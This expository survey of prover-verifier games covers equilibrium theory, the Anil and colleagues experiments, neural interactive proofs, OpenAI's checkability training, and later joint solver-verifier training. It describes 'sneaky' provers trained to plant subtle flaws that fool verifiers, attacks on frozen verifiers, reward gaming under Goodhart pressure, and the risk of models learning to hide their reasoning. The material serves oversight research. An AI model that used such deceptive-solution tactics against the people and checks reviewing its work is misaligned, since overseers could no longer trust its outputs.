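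If both players choose at the same time, honest play is an equilibrium, because the verifier has no loss to reduce and the prover already convinces it of every true claim and cannot convince it of a false one. But mutual silence is an equilibrium too. Suppose the prover always sends 2 and the verifier answers 1/2 to every message, so that each has a loss of 0.693. If only the prover changes, by sending honest messages, the verifier still answers 1/2 and the prover's loss stays the same. If only the verifier changes its answer, to another probability q, its loss becomes −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 1/2 and rises to 0.714 at q = 0.6. Changing its reply to the messages 0 and 1 has no effect, because the prover never sends them. The coordination problem is that neither player can gain by changing alone, although together they could bring the verifier's loss to zero.

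This equilibrium disappears if the verifier commits first, because the verifier then judges each strategy by the prover's best reply. If the verifier commits to accepting only the message 1, the prover's best reply is to send 1 whenever the input is 1. The verifier's loss is then zero, compared with 0.693 if it commits to answering 1/2.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. If the verifier's strategy gives some weight to an incomplete rule, there is a true claim that the rule won't accept whatever message the prover sends, so the verifier has a positive loss. If the strategy gives some weight to an unsound rule, some message gets that rule to accept a false claim. A prover making its best reply will send such a message, so the loss is again positive. The proof assumes that the verifier also has a complete and sound rule available. Switching to that rule would bring the loss to zero,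 so no strategy that gives weight to a flawed rule can be an equilibrium.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues later proved a version of this result with looser assumptions about the losses (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). Kim and Lee proved another for a prover that rewrites a fixed model's solutions in a checkable form (*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, 2026).

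### What gradient descent finds

An honest equilibrium is of little use if training does not reach it. Anil and colleagues studied this in a game they call the binary erasure channel, which resembles the two-input example. The prover can send the token 1 only when the input is 1, and the token 0 only when the input is 0. It can send any of several ambiguous tokens at any time. Let a be the probability that it sends the token 1 when the input is 1, and b the probability that it sends the token 0 when the input is 0. The chance that an ambiguous token comes from a true claim is then

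q = (1 − a) / (2 − a − b)

If a and b both start at 1/2, q is 1/2. The verifier accepts the token 1 almost every time and an ambiguous token half of the time, so training raises a. The verifier almost never accepts the token 0, so training lowers b, and the prover sends the ambiguous token for more false claims. Once a has risen to 0.9 and b has fallen to 0.1, only a tenth of the ambiguous tokens come from true claims, and the verifier learns to accept them less often. This strengthens the prover's incentive to send the token 1 for true claims. In the end, the prover does so for every true claim, and the verifier accepts only that token.

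Anil and colleagues proved this convergence under two main conditions. The verifier must learn much faster than the prover, and the prover must start with some chance of sending each token. The second condition prevents the coordination problem, because a verifier can't learn the meaning of a token it never receives.

A prover that anticipates how the verifier will adapt learns the opposite behaviour. At a = b = 1/2, the ordinary gradient of its loss with respect to a is −log 2, or −0.69, so training raises a. Accounting for the verifier's reply adds 1, making the gradient +0.31, so training lowers a instead. Each true claim the prover proves leaves fewer true claims among the ambiguous tokens, so the verifier trusts those tokens less. In this game, the prover loses more from that drop in trust than it gains from the proof, so it ends up sending only ambiguous tokens.

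Looking ahead helped in the experiment by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, where the executor could respond to a more accurate reviewer by writing better answers. The prover in this game cannot choose which claims it defends, so a more accurate verifier makes it lose on every false claim. A prover that looks ahead therefore avoids making the verifier more accurate.

### Finding the plus

Anil and colleagues then trained small networks on two tasks. The first was the erasure channel with 16 tokens. The second was to classify images of a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares by whether the single 3 × 3 plus sign in the grid was red or blue. The prover saw the whole image and sent a message of 32 numbers, always arguing that the plus was blue. The verifier converted the message into four positions, looked at an enlarged patch of the image at each one, and classified the image from those patches alone.

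They tested the verifier by freezing it and then attacking it, rather than by its accuracy during training, because it might be relying on a "tell", an accidental feature of the prover's messages that correlates with whether a claim is true. A prover that stopped giving the tell would then deceive it. In the first attack, they trained the prover against the frozen verifier for 500 more steps. In the second, they removed the prover's network and used a powerful optimiser to adjust the numbers in the message directly to make the verifier accept.

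For comparison, they trained other verifiers with fully cooperative provers, whose loss fell when the verifier answered correctly, whether yes or no. The table gives the results of both attacks. The original tables label the figures for false claims "precision", but their captions use the term "specificity", the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Only that reading of the figures is consistent with a verifier that also accepts every true claim.

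| Task and training | True claims accepted | False claims rejected, trained prover | False claims rejected, optimised messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel, prover-verifier game | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Erasure channel, cooperative | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus, prover-verifier game | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Plus, cooperative | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All the verifiers were trained on correct labels, so correct labels alone did not make them robust. A verifier trained only with helpful messages has no incentive to learn to check them. The prover can simply signal the answer, and a verifier that accepts the signal is always right until a prover signals yes for a false claim. The verifiers from the game received misleading messages throughout training. The prover sent the position of a blue plus if the image contained one, and otherwise the position of the most convincing patch it could find.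 In the second case, the verifier checked that patch and rejected the claim.

These frozen verifiers were also far more robust than the GAN discriminators that Farnia and Ozdaglar froze, because whether a patch contains a blue plus doesn't depend on which prover points to it.

The plus result is a best case, however. Anil and colleagues reported the best of four training runs, and within it the saved version that did best against directly optimised messages. They note that the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The verifier was also designed to turn messages into places to look, so the networks only had to learn what to point at. Finally, failing to find a deceptive message through optimisation does not prove that none exists.

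Anil and colleagues also had to tune the training. In the erasure channel, they updated the verifier five times for each prover update. In the plus task, they first trained the prover to classify the images itself with about 80% accuracy, so that its early messages would contain useful information and the verifier would be less likely to start ignoring them. Pretraining the prover until it stopped improving made the results worse. Later in training, they gave the prover up to 15 updates per round whenever the verifier was doing well, which helped turn nearly robust protocols into robust ones.

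### Letting the verifier ask questions

In these games the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, argue that this limits what the verifier can check, and that the original theory breaks down once the verifier may make mistakes. They call a protocol valid if

chance of rejecting a true claim + chance of accepting a false claim < 1

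where the first term assumes the intended prover and the second the most deceptive one. This is a weak requirement, but repetition can strengthen it. If a protocol always accepts true claims and accepts a false one with probability 5/8, ten independent runs that must all end in acceptance let a false claim through less than 1% of the time.

Hammond and Adam-Day constructed a one-message game with these error rates. Under the prescribed messages, the verifier accepts false claims with probability 3/8. For one false claim, the prover can raise this to 5/8 by sending a different message, so the protocol is valid but not an equilibrium. They argue that an equilibrium also need not be a valid protocol. Their calculation for that case is less convincing because it treats a message as rejected even though all of the verifier's rules accept it.

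Their main new protocol, nip, lets the verifier question the prover over several rounds. It also replaces average losses with worst-case ones:

verifier's loss = worst error rate on a true claim + worst error rate on a false claim

prover's loss = worst error rate on a true claim − worst error rate on a false claim

The players still cooperate on true claims and compete on false ones, but averaging can no longer hide a rare false claim that always passes. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that a protocol in this game is valid if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

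They compared nip with several other protocols. In the table, each class of problems contains the ones above it. NP covers problems whose solutions have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and MA allows the check to use randomness. PSPACE covers problems a computer can solve with modest memory, however long it takes, and NEXP includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. The classes apply to ideal players, with a prover that has unlimited computing power.

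| Protocol | Provers and messages | Problems that an ideal verifier could check |
|---|---|---|
| adp | One prover sends one message | NP |
| mac | A helpful or a misleading prover sends one message | MA |
| debate | Two provers argue for opposite answers over several rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | One prover answers questions over several rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | Two provers with the same goal answer questions separately | NEXP |

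The adp protocol is the original game. In mnip, the verifier can cross-examine two provers, which cannot communicate during questioning. Two other variants also require that the verifier learn nothing from the exchange except the answer, which could make it harder to copy a valuable model by questioning it.

The mac protocol comes from *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), which offers a guarantee for imperfect players. A helpful prover, Merlin, or a misleading one, Morgana, selects a feature of the input, and the verifier, Arthur, uses that feature to classify the input or abstains. The theorem uses two measurable error rates to give a lower bound on how reliably Merlin's features indicate the class. If both error rates are 5%, the classes are balanced, and the terms for Morgana's relative success and for correlations between features are both 1, the bound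 is 90%. Lowering Morgana's relative success to 0.1 reduces the bound to about 60%, so a low error rate against a weak adversary is weak evidence of soundness. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which applies the method to higher-level concepts, notes that an exhaustive search for the best Morgana is infeasible with high-dimensional data.

### Graphs and programs

Hammond and Adam-Day first tested their protocols on graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) are the same apart from the labels of their points. They trained on about 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points each. The verifier's neural network had too few layers to distinguish all the pairs on its own. With nip, verifiers learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly. None of the other protocols tested here (adp, debate and mnip) improved performance.

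A simple strategy explains the difference. The verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover can find a similar point, the graphs are probably the same. Under adp the verifier sends no messages, so it can't use this strategy. Under mnip it can, and mnip is in theory the most powerful protocol, but the strategy was harder to learn with two provers. A protocol's theoretical power is therefore a poor guide to what the players will learn.

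The second task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification. The data contained 4,877 programming problems, each with one correct solution and one into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. The median bug changed only seven characters, and every faulty program failed at least one test. GPT-4o served as the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifiers. Hammond and Adam-Day trained both sides for eight rounds by expert iteration, which fine-tunes each model on its own conversations that ended in a reward.

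Every protocol was somewhat more accurate on new problems than a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip gained the most, about 11%. To approximate the worst case, the researchers ran each problem ten times and counted the problems the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and mnip did best.

Some of that advantage came from a flaw in training. The lone verifier and the verifier in debate both started out rejecting too many programs. Expert iteration kept only the conversations in which the verifier was right, and for a verifier that mostly rejects, these are mostly rejections of faulty programs, so training reinforced the bias toward rejection. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that this hurt debate more than the other interactive protocols because pointing to one bug is easier than showing that a whole program has none.

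They corrected this by replacing the verifier's verdict with the correct one in some of the training conversations, starting at 80% and falling to none. The worst-case results improved for every protocol, especially debate. But the lone verifier's average accuracy also rose a lot, while the protocols' averages changed little, so the 11% gain depends partly on a weak baseline. Some of the improvement also came without training, since having a prover to question made the verifier more accurate even before either model was fine-tuned.

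### Where training departs from the theory

The theorems favour a verifier that commits first, but the experiments did not train one. To commit first, a verifier would have to update its weights based on how the prover will respond, which is impractical to compute for large networks. Anil and colleagues therefore looked for Nash equilibria, which include every equilibrium where the verifier commits first but also the silent one. Their test with a frozen verifier is a partial substitute, since it gives the prover time to find its best reply. Hammond and Adam-Day describe methods that approximate committing first by having the prover learn faster than the verifier, but they did not use these methods in their experiments. In the erasure channel experiment, the verifier learned faster than the prover, and the two still reached the honest protocol because the prover's updates never accounted for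 the verifier's response.

The proofs also assume that the players can find their best strategies. Kirchner and colleagues point out that their version of the theorem covers provers that can represent any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, whereas language models give random outputs and can represent only some mappings. No theorem guarantees that training large networks will find a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently. In practice, developers can aim for an approximate, local one. Anil and colleagues warn that systems deployed before they reach equilibrium may behave unexpectedly.

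Worst-case losses are also hard to minimise, because no finite set of examples contains every deceptive message or every hard problem. The code experiment did not directly minimise either player's worst-case loss. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that a low average loss can be enough if, roughly, similar problems have similar error rates and bad cases are not too rare. A program with a seven-character bug may not meet these conditions, because it is almost identical to a correct one.

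Classical proofs also assume that the verifier carries out each check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops this assumption for a person who reviews a model's claims. One of its examples is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 20 requirements but fails one, and the reviewer checks one at random each time. With sixty perfect checks, the false claim would pass only 4.6% of the time. But if each check has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a requirement that is met, and a single failure means rejection, a schedule that meets all 20 would pass sixty checks only 55% of the time. More checking makes a review sounder but less complete, because it rejects more false claims and also more true ones, so the best number of checks depends on how reliable each one is.

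## OpenAI's checkability training: a large solver against small verifiers

The verifier in the plus-sign game only had to recognise a few coloured squares. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a similar game could teach a language model to write mathematical solutions that are easy to check. Their prover wrote solutions to grade-school word problems, and a much smaller verifier scored them. They used this method, which they called checkability training, to improve legibility, which is how easily a weaker model or a person can check whether work is correct.

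### Correct answers that people struggle to check

For comparison, OpenAI trained a prover without a verifier. A program compared each final answer with the known one, and reinforcement learning rewarded matches. The prover became much more accurate, but it also began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. After about 8,000 steps, accuracy fell sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

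To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. The contractors made 15,983 judgements on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary for general readers, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the latter. Accuracy fell most on problems that the prover could not solve reliably, where readers most need to spot mistakes.

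### One round of training

The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family and had been lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text, including human-written proofs and derivations. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set of grade-school problems, then split the combined set in half so that the two models never trained on the same problem.

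Each round has two phases. In the first, the verifier starts again from its original weights and learns from labelled solutions by the base prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect. It learns by comparison. If V is the score it gives a solution, its loss for a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem is

verifier's loss = −log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)) + a small penalty on V²

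where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Leaving the penalty aside, the loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the correct solution scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The penalty keeps scores near zero. Without it, the verifier could add any constant to all the scores for a problem without changing its loss.

In the second phase, the verifier is frozen and the prover trains against it, also starting from its original weights. A prompt randomly assigns the prover a helpful or sneaky role. It should write a correct solution in the helpful role and an incorrect one in the sneaky role, aiming for a high verifier score in both. The sneaky prompt refers to a "dishonest mode" and asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The new prover's solutions from both roles are then added to the verifier's training data for the next round.

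Only the training data change between rounds. Old solutions stay in the mixture, so later verifiers still learn from tricks that worked on earlier ones. RARO's replay buffer serves the same purpose. Freezing the verifier while the prover looks for its best reply roughly imitates a verifier that commits first, the order of play that favours honest proofs in theory.

### Three ways to reward the prover

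Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. A solution "fits the role" if it is correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, and let v′ be v minus the average score for the batch, which contains several solutions to one problem in one role.

- The signed reward is v′ if the solution scores above average and fits the role, −v′ if it scores above average and does not fit, and −1 if it scores average or below. (The paper's name for it is Signed Relative Convincingness.)
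- The gated reward is v if the solution fits the role and −2 if it does not. (The paper's name is Correctness-Gated Convincingness.)
- The score-only reward is v, whatever the role and whether or not the solution is correct.

The table applies them to four invented solutions. Their scores average zero, so v and v′ are the same.

| Solution and score | Helpful, signed | Helpful, gated | Sneaky, signed | Sneaky, gated | Score only |
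|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Under the gated reward, a solver in the helpful role earns more for either correct solution than for either wrong one. The signed reward gives priority to persuading the verifier, so the correct solution with a score of −0.5 earns less than the wrong one with a score of 0.5.

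The signed reward worked better in practice, although in theory the gated reward should be the better choice. Kirchner and colleagues' theorem about verifiers that commit first assumes that a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't. The gated reward meets this condition as long as every score stays above −2, while the signed reward breaks it.

### Why the gated reward trained worse

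With the signed reward, the sneaky role needed more training steps each round before its wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful role's correct ones. With the gated reward, the number of steps fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose only from round 5, so the verifier was not getting steadily harder to fool.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles came to write in different styles. Most correct solutions in the verifier's training data came from the helpful role and most incorrect ones from the sneaky role. If the roles write differently, the verifier can predict correctness from the style without checking the mathematics. Anil and colleagues looked for this kind of accidental cue when they attacked their frozen verifiers. Balancing correct and incorrect solutions doesn't remove the cue, because each kind still comes mostly from one role.

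OpenAI's researchers tested how much the two roles' styles differed by training a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. They measured its success by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. With the signed reward, this area came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

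The example suggests how the gated reward could cause this. In the sneaky role, the obviously wrong solution earns −1.5, more than either correct solution. The prover can therefore raise its reward by writing wrong solutions of any kind, even before it learns to make them convincing. Under the signed reward, the same solution earns −1, no more than an unconvincing correct one. This explanation matches the training results, where the sneaky role's accuracy fell quickly under the gated reward while its scores from the verifier rose more slowly.

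The explanation is still a hypothesis because no experiment removed the difference in style while keeping the gated reward. Kirchner and colleagues also tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the signed reward and reused it for the gated one, which may have put the gated reward at a disadvantage.

### Are the later verifiers harder to fool?

The two roles share one set of weights, so training the helpful role could slow the sneaky one down, and the rising number of steps under the signed reward might not be due to a better verifier. Kirchner and colleagues therefore froze the verifiers from five rounds and trained new provers only to attack them, once with each of the three rewards. They counted an attack with the signed or gated reward as successful when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. They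 counted a score-only attack as successful when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

Attacks on later verifiers generally took longer, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, attackers with the signed and score-only rewards kept finding exploits until round 4. These figures measure how much reinforcement learning an attacker needs, so they are weak evidence about other methods of attack. Unlike Anil and colleagues, who searched directly for deceptive messages, Kirchner and colleagues did not search directly for deceptive solutions. They note that a fuller evaluation would include other common attacks on language models.

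They also asked each verifier to choose the best of n solutions by the helpful prover from the same round. Half of the solutions were correct, so a more accurate prover could not improve the result by supplying more correct ones. The verifier's top choice was correct more often in later rounds. But each verifier judged a different prover's work, so some of the improvement may have come from solutions that were easier to judge.

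### Subtler flaws and easier checks

One problem shows how the sneaky solutions changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? The correct answer is 45. In an example from round 1, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In an example from round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in this version is right, so a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the solution with the problem.

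Kirchner and colleagues measured this change by having GPT-4 rate small portions of each sneaky solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in a solution stayed very low. The flaws therefore occupied smaller parts of otherwise sound solutions, but GPT-4 could still detect them.

A weak pilot study suggests that people also found the flaws harder to spot. Ten contractors judged solutions from the rounds in order over about a month, with one minute per solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell in later rounds. Practice would normally have raised their accuracy, but fatigue could have lowered it, so the decline is not clear evidence that the flaws became subtler.

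The main study randomised which solutions each of its 75 contractors saw, and provides much better evidence about the helpful prover. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting model's, although the prover now solved far more problems. Checkability training therefore preserved the starting model's legibility without clearly improving it. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training the prover to satisfy a small model, with no people involved, had made its work easier for people to check.

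The study left out problems for which all 128 sampled solutions were correct or all were incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round, so the finding applies to problems that the prover solved only some of the time. The people checking the solutions were also under time pressure, and people with ten minutes and a calculator might be better at checking the correctness-only prover's solutions.

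### How closely matched the two sides should be

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes. Training went much the same way when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Outside this range, it failed in two different ways.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. In one sample, the prover answered the question about Shawna's father with several sentences about defining "useful concepts", then gave Aliya's age in dollars and concluded that someone had paid 385 dollars. A verifier this small may be unable to check even simple solutions, in which case training would reward phrases it happens to score highly.

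When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. A verifier that can solve the problem itself may also ignore the prover's reasoning, as in the original prover-verifier game. Poor training settings could also explain the failures at both extremes, since the researchers tuned the data mixture only for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

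Later work suggests that equal size is not always an obstacle. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, a "sneaky generator" and a "critic", which acts as a reviewer because it gives the verdict itself. The generator changes one correct step of a solution into a wrong one, and the critic judges steps one at a time. To confirm that a changed step is wrong, another model tries several times to finish the solution from the original step and from the changed one. The pair of steps counts only if at least 75% of the attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the changed one. The winner of each contest receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1.

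After one round of this training, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of reasoning steps labelled by people, rose from 70.8% to 76.8%. When Chen and colleagues matched the new generator against the new critic, the generator won only 13.2% of the contests, and a critic trained on the results scored 72.0%. The new generator won 32.5% of its contests against the original critic. When they retrained the original critic on those contests and the first round's data, it reached 77.7%. The gain over the first round is small, but the drop to 72.0% shows that training against an opponent that usually loses can make a critic worse.

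Exposure to sneaky work can also make a reviewer too suspicious. On PRM800K, another set of labelled steps, the critic caught 86.1% of wrong steps after the first round, up from 74.2%, but accepted 59.4% of correct steps, down from 67.8%. After the second, more balanced round, it caught 76.9% of wrong steps and accepted 74.8% of correct ones. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a similar contest, in which a generator corrupts correct steps and a reward model learns to detect the errors.

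### Training on the verifier's score alone

Kirchner and colleagues also ran full training with the score-only reward, in which the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded with the verifier's score. They called this method iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Each round continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, which meant that it had learned to get high scores with wrong solutions. The next verifier then trained on correct and incorrect solutions from every stage of that decline.

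This training resembles RLHF with a retrained reward model, except that every output has a correctness label. It made verifiers more robust, and in later rounds the prover generally needed more steps before its accuracy collapsed. Verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute benefited most, while those with 0.1% or less, and those as large as the prover, benefited less.

The improvement did not fully carry over to other attacks. Against attackers that used the signed or gated reward, these verifiers became more robust in some rounds but not in others. People's accuracy in judging the prover's solutions did not change significantly over three rounds, but this result comes from the flawed pilot study, where fatigue might have hidden an improvement. There is therefore no good evidence either way on whether score-only training helps people.

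### What the labels leave out

Checkability training needs a known answer for every training problem, both to train the verifier and to decide whether a solution fits the prover's role. Developers would most like help with tasks that have no known answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover trained on many kinds of labelled problems might also write legibly about unlabelled ones, but they did not test this. They used only one dataset, of grade-school problems that are easy and have fairly standard solutions. Some judgements, such as recognising a face, are also hard to justify in words.

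The labels also cover only final answers. A solution that reaches the right number through invalid steps counts as correct, so the helpful prover earns reward for it and the verifier learns to score it highly. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often this happens on synthetic grade-school problems where a program can check each step. They trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, only on valid solutions. On problems as hard as the training ones, almost all correct answers came with valid steps. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid steps. More than half of those solutions had no errors of arithmetic or form and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, much like the sneaky solution that made Shawna 15.

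The rate may be very different for larger models, but the problem affects any reviewer trained on final answers. It may also affect the human study. The contractors had to judge the whole solution, not just the answer, so a contractor who rightly rejected a solution for an invalid step would presumably have been marked wrong if its final answer was correct.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively. According to OpenAI, checkability training improved accuracy half as much as correctness-only training, which would put the starting model's accuracy at about 40%.

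The idea of such a tax comes from Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which defined a performance tax as the ability a model loses when developers align it. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computing power the model needs to regain its earlier performance. For example, the tax is 100% if the model must always generate two answers and keep the better one. Leike argued that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, whereas a model that does alignment research might be worth using at 10 or even 100 times the cost. Kirchner and colleagues reported the tax only as lost accuracy, so their result does not show how much extra computing power would make up the loss.

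The 20-point gap may also overstate how much accuracy is lost by making solutions legible. It compares the helpful prover with one trained only for correctness, whose solutions people struggled to judge. Stopping that training earlier might have produced a less accurate but more legible prover. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this, but did not know of a principled way to choose when to stop.

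Newer models show some evidence of a similar tension. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) from 12 open models. They gave two much weaker models the first part of each trace, cut off at many points, and measured how often the weaker models then reached the correct answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the twelve for helpfulness.

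But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for helpfulness and was among the four most accurate, so high accuracy does not rule out a useful trace. The twelve models also differ in size, training and style, so the correlation doesn't show that training for accuracy caused the difference. The test measures only whether a weaker model can continue correct work, whereas a verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' game also has to reject work designed to mislead it.

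### A separate translator

In checkability training, the prover works out the answer and explains it in the same solution, so pressure to make the explanation clear may interfere with working out the answer. Kirchner and colleagues proposed separating the two tasks by letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution. They also thought leaving the solver's reasoning alone would be safer, since training it to look good to a reviewer might teach the model to hide its intentions.

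Kim and Lee built such a system, which they call a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first trained a solver only for correctness and fixed its weights. A translator then rewrote the solver's solutions in one of two roles. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's final answer, and the sneaky translator had to argue convincingly for a wrong one. The sneaky translator also received the correct answer, so it could avoid that answer without having to solve the problem. As in the original method, the verifier started each round from its original weights and trained on labelled solutions from all rounds so far.

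The translator's reward is a variant of the signed reward. Let v′ be a translation's score relative to other translations of the same solution, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The faithful role receives

- −2 if the translation changes the solver's answer or scores average or below
- v′ if it keeps the answer, scores above average and the solver was right
- −v′ if it keeps the answer, scores above average and the solver was wrong

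The minus sign in the last case only partly discourages convincing translations of wrong answers. Kim and Lee compared four translations at a time, which limits v′ to about 1.7, so an above-average translation of a wrong answer always earns more than the −2 for a below-average one. For wrong answers, the reward favours translations that are only slightly more convincing than average, so the verifier still has to reject the solver's mistakes.

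They used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, and trained for eight rounds. On 1,024 test problems, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6 |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0 |
| The same solver with the faithful translator | 56.9 |
| Single prover, trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' | 22.3 |

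The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. This follows largely from the design, because a translator that copies the final answer is exactly as accurate as the solver. The comparison with the single prover is less informative than it looks. The single prover's gap of almost 35 points is much larger than the original 20, and Kim and Lee changed the models, the learning algorithm, the verifier's loss and the prompts. They also stopped that training at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They note that letting a single prover reason before it writes its solution might also remove much of the tax.

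The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. Whether the translations became easier to check is more important, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They report that the faithful translations generally became shorter and better structured. In their one example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The first translation showed every step, including 42 + 126 = 168. The translation from round 8 was much shorter but left out the addition, giving only the two daily figures and the answer 168. The sneaky translation from the same round gave the same two figures and the answer 126, so a reader has to add the figures to find out which answer is right.

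A faithful translation also doesn't have to describe how the solver reached its answer. The reward depends only on whether the final answers match, so the translator can support the solver's answer with different steps. A reader can still use the translation to check whether the answer is correct, but not to monitor the solver's reasoning.

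## Language models trained as solver and verifier at once

In OpenAI's checkability training, the prover and the verifier trained in long alternating turns, and each restarted from its original weights every round. Since 2025, several groups have trained both within a single run, so each learns from the other's current outputs. In some of these systems, one language model plays both roles with the same weights, so every update to the solver (the executor) also changes the verifier that judges its next answers. The systems differ most in the outside reference they use to keep the verifier accurate, which ranges from a known answer for every problem to no reference.

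### An answer key for both sides

In *RL Tango*, Zha, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two separate 7-billion-parameter models on 455,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The solver writes its solution in marked steps. The verifier judges each step correct or incorrect, with reasons, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Training updates the solver three times for each verifier update.

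The solver has two sources of reward. It earns 1 if its final answer matches the known one. In a solution with K steps, it also earns 1/K for each step that the verifier marks correct and loses 1/K for each step marked incorrect, so adding steps does not by itself raise the reward. The trainer computes a separate advantage from each source and mixes them:

solver's advantage = (1 − α) × advantage from the answer + α × advantage from the step marks

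In the main runs, α starts at 0.1 and shrinks to 0.001, so the verifier guides the solver mostly in early training, and the solver has little to gain from exploiting it later. The verifier is trained without labels for individual steps. It gets a reward of 1 when its verdict on the whole solution agrees with the answer key, plus a smaller reward for using the right format.

Even with an answer key, the verifier at first learned to reject every solution, because most early solutions were wrong and answering "incorrect" was usually right. Zha and colleagues corrected this by weighting correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency. If one solution in ten is correct, each correct solution counts three times as much as an incorrect one. The incorrect solutions still have more total weight, but by three to one instead of nine to one.

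After 200 solver updates, the solver averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for the same model trained only on final answers. On the hardest benchmark, AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 10% to 20%, a difference of three questions. The verifier also improved, scoring 43.9 on ProcessBench, which requires finding the first mistake in a solution. This was the best result among models of its size in the comparison. A 72-billion-parameter model averaged slightly more (45.5) but did worse on the benchmark's two hardest parts.

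The verifier's reasons can be wrong even when its verdict is right, because the answer key covers only the final verdict. In one published example, the solver counts the whole numbers n for which an expression with logarithms is real and gets 1,000, but the correct count is 901. The verifier rejects the solution, which earns the reward, but its own count of 899 is also wrong because it leaves out n = 1 and n = 100.

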